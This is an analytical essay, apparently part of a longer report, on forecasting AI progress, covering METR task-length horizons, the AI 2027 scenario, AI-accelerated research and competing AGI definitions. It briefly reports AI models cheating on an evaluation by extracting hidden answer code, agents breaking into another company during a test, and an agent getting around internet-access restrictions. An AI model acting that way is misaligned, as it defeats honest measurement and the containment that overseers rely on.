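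The pattern has exceptions. The score for altered images was lower than forecast, even though that benchmark also has fixed questions and developers were trying to raise the score. Simon's chess prediction had an equally clear target but came true thirty years late. AI has also spread quickly in some ways. Alexander points out that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal computer companies at the same stage. People can start using a chatbot without anyone losing a job, so AI use can grow quickly even while AI replaces workers slowly.

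A clear target has sometimes helped forecasters, though it doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. By extending the line, they correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. The paper suggests that most other AI forecasts failed because nobody had a comparable measure of progress towards "machine intelligence". *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) cites evidence that short-term and quantitative forecasts of technology do better than long-term and qualitative ones.

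The MATH forecast was short-term and quantitative, and it was badly wrong. Russell and Norvig could extrapolate from thirty years of ratings for chess programs, which had improved fairly steadily as computers got faster. Steinhardt's forecasters had a new benchmark with hardly any history, just as developers began training much larger models on mathematical text. Simon had no long record of chess ratings in 1957 either. So the pattern of early scores and late replacement describes language models since about 2020 better than AI as a whole.

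### What nobody can score yet

Armstrong and colleagues, drawing on the work of the psychologist James Shanteau, write that experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out every day, while someone who predicts HLMI for 2047 may never find out. Sarma and colleagues accordingly list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Good results on one-year questions wouldn't make up for this lack, since a person can be good at predicting next year's benchmark scores and bad at predicting what machines will do in 2050.

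Sarma and colleagues think the general move towards earlier dates is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But these methods are less independent than they look, because the researchers surveyed can read the models, and market traders can read both the models and the surveys. If one influential model is wrong, it may mislead both groups.

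The choice of respondents is another problem. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. These researchers may well expect HLMI sooner than academics do. The mix of nationalities also matters. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

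Nobody knows how much the people who didn't reply differ from those who did. In a forum discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano considered what would happen if researchers who worry about AI were three times as likely to answer. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If the true share were 20%, worried researchers would send 60 replies for every 80 from the others, or 43% of the total. The true share would then be about half the reported one, but still a substantial minority. The same kind of bias could shift the HLMI date in either direction.

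Forecasters and judges also have to agree on what happened. For some questions that have no objective test, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panelists to predict what the panel itself will say. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers criticized it, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The difference is important because someone who is sure that progress will not be rapid might still expect a quarter of the panel to say it had been.

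Panels may be no better at settling whether AGI has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Twenty-three researchers (about 22%) said that AGI already existed. Only 20 said that current methods were enough to build it, so at least three of those who thought AGI had arrived did not say that current methods were enough.

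## Task-length trends and the AI 2027 scenario

Russell and Norvig could predict when a computer would beat Kasparov because chess programs had ratings going back thirty years. Since 2025, forecasters have had a similar record for software work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete by how long the task takes a skilled human, and calls this the model's time horizon. The best-known forecast to use this measure, *AI 2027*, describes superintelligent machines arriving around the end of 2027.

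### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data between two formats takes about an hour, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies thirtyfold takes eight hours. METR got most of these times by having skilled people attempt the tasks and taking the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took.

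The models then tried each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the time $t$ that a person needs:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because a task of that length gives a success rate of one half, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply that $\beta$ is close to 1, which gives these success rates:

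| Time a person needs | Chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

If the curve holds that far, the model is 99% reliable only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them, since models usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

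The human times come from people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested some tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. An hour's work for a contractor could therefore take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes, so a model with a one-hour horizon is less useful to the maintainer than it sounds.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as having to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the people timed on them so few and unrepresentative,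 that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

This objection is stronger against any one model's horizon than against the trend. If every horizon is ten times too long, correcting them delays each milestone by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at seven months per doubling. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, but none of their tasks was as messy as a research project. If real tasks get messier as they get longer, horizons for real work could grow more slowly than the ones METR measured.

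### From GPT-4 to the 16-hour ceiling

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and measured 14 models again. The first five rows below come from that release, and the last two from later additions to METR's website:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
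| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%.

The doubling time for task length depends on the starting date. It is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or growth of about 3.6, 7 and 17 times a year. It also depends on the tasks. Switching to the new set of tasks was enough to cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because GPT-4 did worse on the new set and GPT-5 did better.

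METR has nearly run out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 hours to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns on its website that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

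Cheating also complicates measurement. METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In the title of METR's next capabilities review, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

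The measurements are still good enough to show that the original trend was too slow. Extending it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the 2025 paper's rate of one doubling every 212 days gives a horizon of about 3.6 hours for March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview. The measured horizon was at least four times as long. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and now works at METR, also underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

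### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes $\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$ doublings. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours, so getting to a month at 80% reliability takes about 5.8. The time this needs depends on the doubling rate:

| Doubling time | A month at 50% | A month at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 10 months | 17 months |
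| 4 months (Anthropic's estimate in June 2026) | 13.5 months | 23 months |
| 212 days (METR's original trend) | 24 months | 40 months |

Projected from March 2026, the 50% horizon reaches one month between January 2027 and March 2028, and the 80% horizon reaches one month between August 2027 and July 2029. Kwa and colleagues had expected the 50% horizon to pass one month between late 2028 and early 2031.

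These dates are less precise than they look. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is about 3.6 doublings wide, more than the gap between 16 hours and a month. A 50% horizon of a month would mean only that a model completes about half of the self-contained software tasks that take a newcomer a month. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that people had taken METR's paper as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, although METR's paper says little about AGI.

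### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) appeared in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and now led the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The scenario follows an invented American company called OpenBrain, month by month:

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents are impressive but unreliable |
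| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster |
| Late 2026 | AI disrupts the job market for junior programmers |
| January 2027 | AI triples the speed of progress on algorithms |
| March 2027 | OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which does any coding task its best engineers can do, faster and more cheaply |
| September 2027 | AI researchers better than any human make a year's progress on algorithms every week |
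| Around the end of 2027 | superintelligence |

AI 2027 adds dates and rates to the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965. It has two endings. In one, the United States and China race ahead and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain pauses its most dangerous system and builds a safer one.

The authors considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year for this, although Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when they published and his colleagues' medians were later. But readers remembered 2027 because of the title and the monthly detail.

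AI 2027 used two models to support its date for the superhuman coder. The first estimated when AI would master a benchmark of machine-learning engineering tasks, then added time for each difference between that benchmark and real work, such as much larger codebases. The second extended METR's trend. It calculated how long the doublings would take between the current 80% horizon and the horizon assumed to qualify a model as a superhuman coder, allowing for AI speeding up research along the way.

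AI 2027 gave a lot of weight to a faster-than-exponential version of the trend, in which each doubling of task length takes less time than the last, on the grounds that the extra skills needed for longer tasks should eventually run out. Going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks takes many new skills, but someone who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year project. A machine that can do everything people do has no maximum task length, so its horizon must become infinite at some point.

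Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and the first doubling takes four months. The last column shows what happens if each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

| Doublings | Horizon | Steady four months each | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 20 months | 16 months |
| 10 | about six weeks of work | 40 months | 26 months |
| 13 | about a year of work | 52 months | 30 months |
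| 20 | more than a century of work | 80 months | 35 months |
| infinitely many | infinite | never | 40 months |

If each doubling instead takes 15% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a year of work after 23 months, in February 2027, close to the scenario's date.

### titotal's critique of the curve

The physicist who writes as titotal criticized these models in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), mainly because the accelerating curve determines the answer almost regardless of the data. In the example above, all the doublings together take 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in July 2028 whatever its starting length. If the 2025 models had managed only tasks of about one second, roughly a thousandth of 15 minutes, year-long tasks would be delayed by 40 months under the steady trend but by less than seven months under the accelerating one.

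titotal also found that the curve fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly, and that the code for the benchmark model ignored a curve the authors had fitted to the benchmark results. The argument that growth must eventually speed up doesn't show that it has started to, or that each doubling should be 10% shorter rather than 2%. METR had compared an exponential with a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite at a finite date, and found that the exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better.

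Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, replied for the AI Futures Project. He accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model and its description. He still thought acceleration was likely, based on the argument about long projects, and said the authors' forecasts had never been based only on the models.

That defence makes the forecast harder to test, because if the authors' judgment can override the forecasting model, an error in that model needn't change the date. The point about long projects is still reasonable, but it is an argument about people, who learn as they work. In 2025 nobody had shown that AI models' skills transfer from short tasks to long ones in the same way.

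### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project publicly graded its own predictions, which few of the forecasters in earlier sections did. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario puts the superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after its publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take about 35 months, which moves the date to March 2028.

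In spring 2026, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours, only a few months behind the curve. Critics had rejected the curve earlier, when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A reader of *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on LessWrong, pointed out that the curve put the horizon at four hours by the end of that year, and called this strong evidence against the curve. Another noted that models scored 75% on a coding benchmark, below the scenario's forecast of 85%. By late 2026 the curve had reached tasks that take people months, and METR's tasks are too short to test that.

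The authors have moved their dates later and then earlier. In December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their old one had. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but a change of about a year and a half in three months, after a few new models, shows how much these dates depend on the latest measurements, which are also the least certain.

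### The trial of experienced developers

*AI 2027* assumes that skill at coding tasks leads to faster research. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested an early step in that process in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real jobs on large projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each job. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

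The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and economists and machine-learning researchers also predicted large savings. Instead, AI increased the programmers' time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The result applies to sixteen experts working on code they knew well with early-2025 tools. It fits METR's finding about maintainers and contractors, since these programmers already had the background knowledge that the models lacked. It also shows that a model with a one-hour time horizon can make skilled people slower.

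METR repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and included the new data in its February progress report (METR, 2026). Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no change. These figures probably understate the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and many held back jobs they didn't want to do unaided. METR thought AI was probably speeding up programmers by early 2026, but METR could no longer measure by how much.

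The 2025 finding that AI tools slowed programmers down is therefore out of date. But the programmers also misjudged their own speed, which still matters because much of the evidence from AI companies consists of staff saying how much faster they work.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

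In May, METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic risk report, partly because the report's staff survey was small and people answer such questions unreliably. METR staff then worked inside the company for eleven weeks from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best outside evidence so far, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

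The figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

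Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in reply that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The company had also been more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version described a speed-up of more than two as plausible.

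Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this puts reality several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario has AI doubling the speed of progress on algorithms in late 2026, while METR's estimate is for a model's overall capabilities, which also depend on computing power. Zvi points out that other forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

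There is also good evidence that the speed-up is smaller or won't last:

- *Catching up.* Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors, which would explain why the figure for all developers is lower. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the gain.
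- *Work other than coding.* Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher, has argued that a company can write far more code without its research speeding up to match. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, research goes at most twice as fast.
- *Weak results on an open problem.* METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made more than twenty times faster. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports, the best two managed gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people spend roughly $2,500 per 1%, so $10,000 of human effort would buy about 4%. Newer models may do better.

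Naam's strongest evidence is about ordinary work inside the companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extending the METR trend with the capabilities index gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026.

Some of that gap is expected, because the companies' tasks are messier and their researchers know the code. The slow growth is also ambiguous, because researchers tend to give better models harder problems, which can hold the success rate down while the models improve. But Naam's figures are closer to the work *AI 2027* is about than METR's benchmark is, and anyone who relies on the benchmark has to explain the difference.

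Together, these results make a real speed-up at Anthropic likely, though its size is uncertain. A single year of faster progress at one company couldn't establish an intelligence explosion.

### AI as normal technology

Two weeks after *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an opposing forecast, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between the invention of methods, the development of products, people's first use of those products and the slow reorganization of work around them. Factory owners had electric motors for about forty years before productivity rose much, because they first had to redesign their buildings and train workers differently.

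Narayanan and Kapoor think AI faces the same limits, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that AI research can speed up indefinitely inside a laboratory. AI systems can learn many of the things they need to know, such as how to run a business, only by trying them in the world, which takes time and can do harm.

The best reply from 2026 is that spending on AI is growing much faster than spending on electricity did. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in 2026. Customers wouldn't keep increasing their spending this fast if the products had no practical use.

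Adoption figures look more like Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, using US Census data, reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would take more than ten years to reach 90%. McKinsey found that 40% of the largest companies were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies seeing any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Revenue can grow much faster than the number of customers if some customers, such as software companies, spend a great deal.

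The *AI 2027* scenario could happen even if the wider economy adopts AI slowly, because its intelligence explosion takes place inside AI companies, which are quick to adopt their own tools and need no regulator's permission to use AI for research. So *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree mainly about whether research can speed up enormously without experience from the rest of the economy. METR's report counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor here, since it found acceleration and no clear bottleneck, but acceleration by a factor of two is still well within what they could call normal.

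In a joint article in *Asterisk* in November 2025, the two groups agreed that AI had so far been a normal technology, but that machines able to do everything people do would not be one. They still disagreed about whether such machines would come soon.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies stopped some of their own work. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model,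 GPT-6.1 Astra.

By then, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on the whole industry to slow down. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that he did so while METR was at Anthropic measuring how much the company had sped up.

A curve fitted to past task-length horizons doesn't include companies' decisions to pause. The story in *AI 2027* did better than its forecasting models because one ending depends on a company pausing a dangerous system, though the fictional pause comes a year after the real ones began. The models of when the superhuman coder would arrive included no such pause.

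A short pause in training hardly affects the trend. At 89 days per doubling, a two-week pause would leave the time horizon about 10% shorter than otherwise, a difference far too small for METR to detect. A six-month pause would leave it about a quarter as long. The effect would be smaller if researchers could keep improving their methods during the pause.

The pauses may distort the measurements more than they slow the research. METR's chart shows public models, so a company that withholds its best model makes progress look slower than it is. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came from models it had not released. A flat stretch in the public trend could therefore mean that progress had stalled, that companies had chosen to wait, or that they were withholding their best systems.

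## The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In 2026 several prominent people in technology said AGI already existed. If they were right, anyone can now score many old forecasts. But they meant different things by AGI, and some didn't define it.

In January the investment firm Sequoia wrote that "AGI is here, now", because AI agents could work on long tasks by themselves. The same essay predicted that agents would reliably complete a day's work by 2028, so Sequoia was applying the term AGI to systems that it thought couldn't do this yet. In February a Comment in Nature argued that AI already had human-level intelligence. *Well, That Happened Fast*, by the blogger Tree of Woe, quotes both pieces.

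Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, also said early on that AGI had been achieved. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia.

On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this was a claim about how people may look back on the period, and that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Brockman conceded that the term is a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Mondaq's *Special Edition* reports, but said he personally thought "we're there". Three days after the launch, Huang said again that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither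 man gave a definition or a test this time.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Much of the excitement about Astra came from its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released the games in March 2026 to test how efficiently a system learns something new, which is what Chollet means by intelligence.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to teach the basic idea, and later levels combine several ideas. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is little help.

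A player's score depends on the number of moves. If a typical successful human needs $h$ moves to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many moves as the human earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5, so a player who finishes only the first three can get at most $(1+2+3)/15 = 40\%$.

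The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human move count is based only on people who completed the level. An ordinary tester therefore scores well below 100%, and OpenAI estimates the average at 48%.

### 62.7% and 99.9%

When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 0.5%. In September Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness shows the model each new screen, controls how much of the earlier game the model can still see, and turns its reply into a move.

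ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes down. In July two OpenAI employees objected to these conditions in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One of them was Ted Sanders, who three years earlier had put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 1%. They complained that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

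ARC Prize then added a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that a model's maker designed for it. For Astra, the adapter keeps the private reasoning between moves and summarizes long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results with both harnesses. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, come from OpenAI, which used its own harness with similar memory features:

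| Model and games | Standard harness | With the maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games, reasoning set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games, high reasoning | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison. But its headline overstates the harness's role, because the better model also made a large difference. Sol had similar memory features when it scored 38.3%, and the public games are easier than the private ones.

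The Standard score is the right one for comparing models, since they all play under the same conditions. The adapter score is probably better for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize nevertheless believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

In April the foundation refused, with good reason, to count scores from specially built harnesses. One such harness raised an older model's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another, because people had put their own strategies into the harness and these didn't transfer to the second game. This objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI's memory settings contain no advice about the games.

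With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize writes that it had expected efficiency would still separate people from AI, so its forecast was too pessimistic. Astra did cost more per game than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished.

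OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is fair for the adapter score. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations people face in life.

### One system, several definitions

Even people who study the subject often leave AGI loosely defined. Fisher and Severini write that they don't have "an overly precise definition in mind". Several groups have tried to be more exact, and where Astra stands depends on which definition is used.

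OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues observe that this doesn't specify which tasks count or what "most" means. If a system outperformed people at 60% of all tasks, but those tasks earned only 40% of all wages, it would outperform them at most work when measured by number of tasks but not when measured by wages. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work, which a language model can't do without a robot.

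OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. Neither score compares Astra with people doing the same jobs, so the scores cannot show whether it meets the charter's definition.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid, *Levels of AGI*, in 2023. It separates narrow systems from general ones and rates both by level of performance, including "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) and "expert" (at least as good as the top 10%). They placed ChatGPT at the emerging level of general AI and said that no general system was competent yet. The grid lets people describe a system as partway to AGI, but Morris and colleagues left the choice of tasks to later work, so two people can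 still disagree about whether Astra is competent.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (October 2025) did choose the tasks. They define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and base their score on a psychological theory of human abilities. The score gives equal weight to ten abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

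That is a gain of 30 points in 29 months, and a straight line would reach 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, so there is no progress to extrapolate for that ability. An overall percentage can also hide such a gap, because a system could score 90% without being able to remember anything it learned last week. That would be a serious handicap in most jobs.

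The forecasting website Metaculus needs definitions that can settle a question. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition
- get at least 90% on a difficult version of the Winograd schemas
- beat 75% of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, having seen fewer than ten such exams in training
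- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms of its first level in less than 100 hours of play

To count as the "first general AI system", a system must, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test with questioners who are trying to expose it, average at least 90% across MMLU's subjects, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

The SAT condition shows how an exact definition can go wrong. Metaculus presumably wanted to exclude systems that had memorized exams, but training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more than ten SATs. A model trained on that data could answer every question correctly and still fail the condition for a reason that has little to do with its ability.

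Sarma and colleagues report that in 2020 forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI in about 2070, and that by early 2026 they expected it in about 2033. In late July 2026, before Astra's launch, the site's forecasts were August 2028 for the weak version of AGI and October 2032 for the general one.

| Standard | How GPT-6 Astra does |
|---|---|
| Human efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 | meets it with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness |
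| OpenAI's charter | nobody has shown that it meets this |
| *Levels of AGI* | at least emerging, arguably competent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | no score at launch |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | probably good enough at the language and mathematics, but may fail because of its training data |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | no sign at launch that it could build the car |

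Metaculus is right to require a single system, because otherwise one system can be credited with another's abilities. In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra helped to formalize and check it. People who cite the proof as evidence that Astra is AGI are combining the abilities of two systems.

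### What the word was worth to Microsoft

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, included an "AGI clause". Under the original clause, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had created AGI. Fortune (2025) writes that OpenAI alone could decide whether it had done so, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature announcement.

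The companies also reportedly defined AGI in financial terms. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a report about documents that OpenAI gave its investors. The documents tied AGI to systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion.

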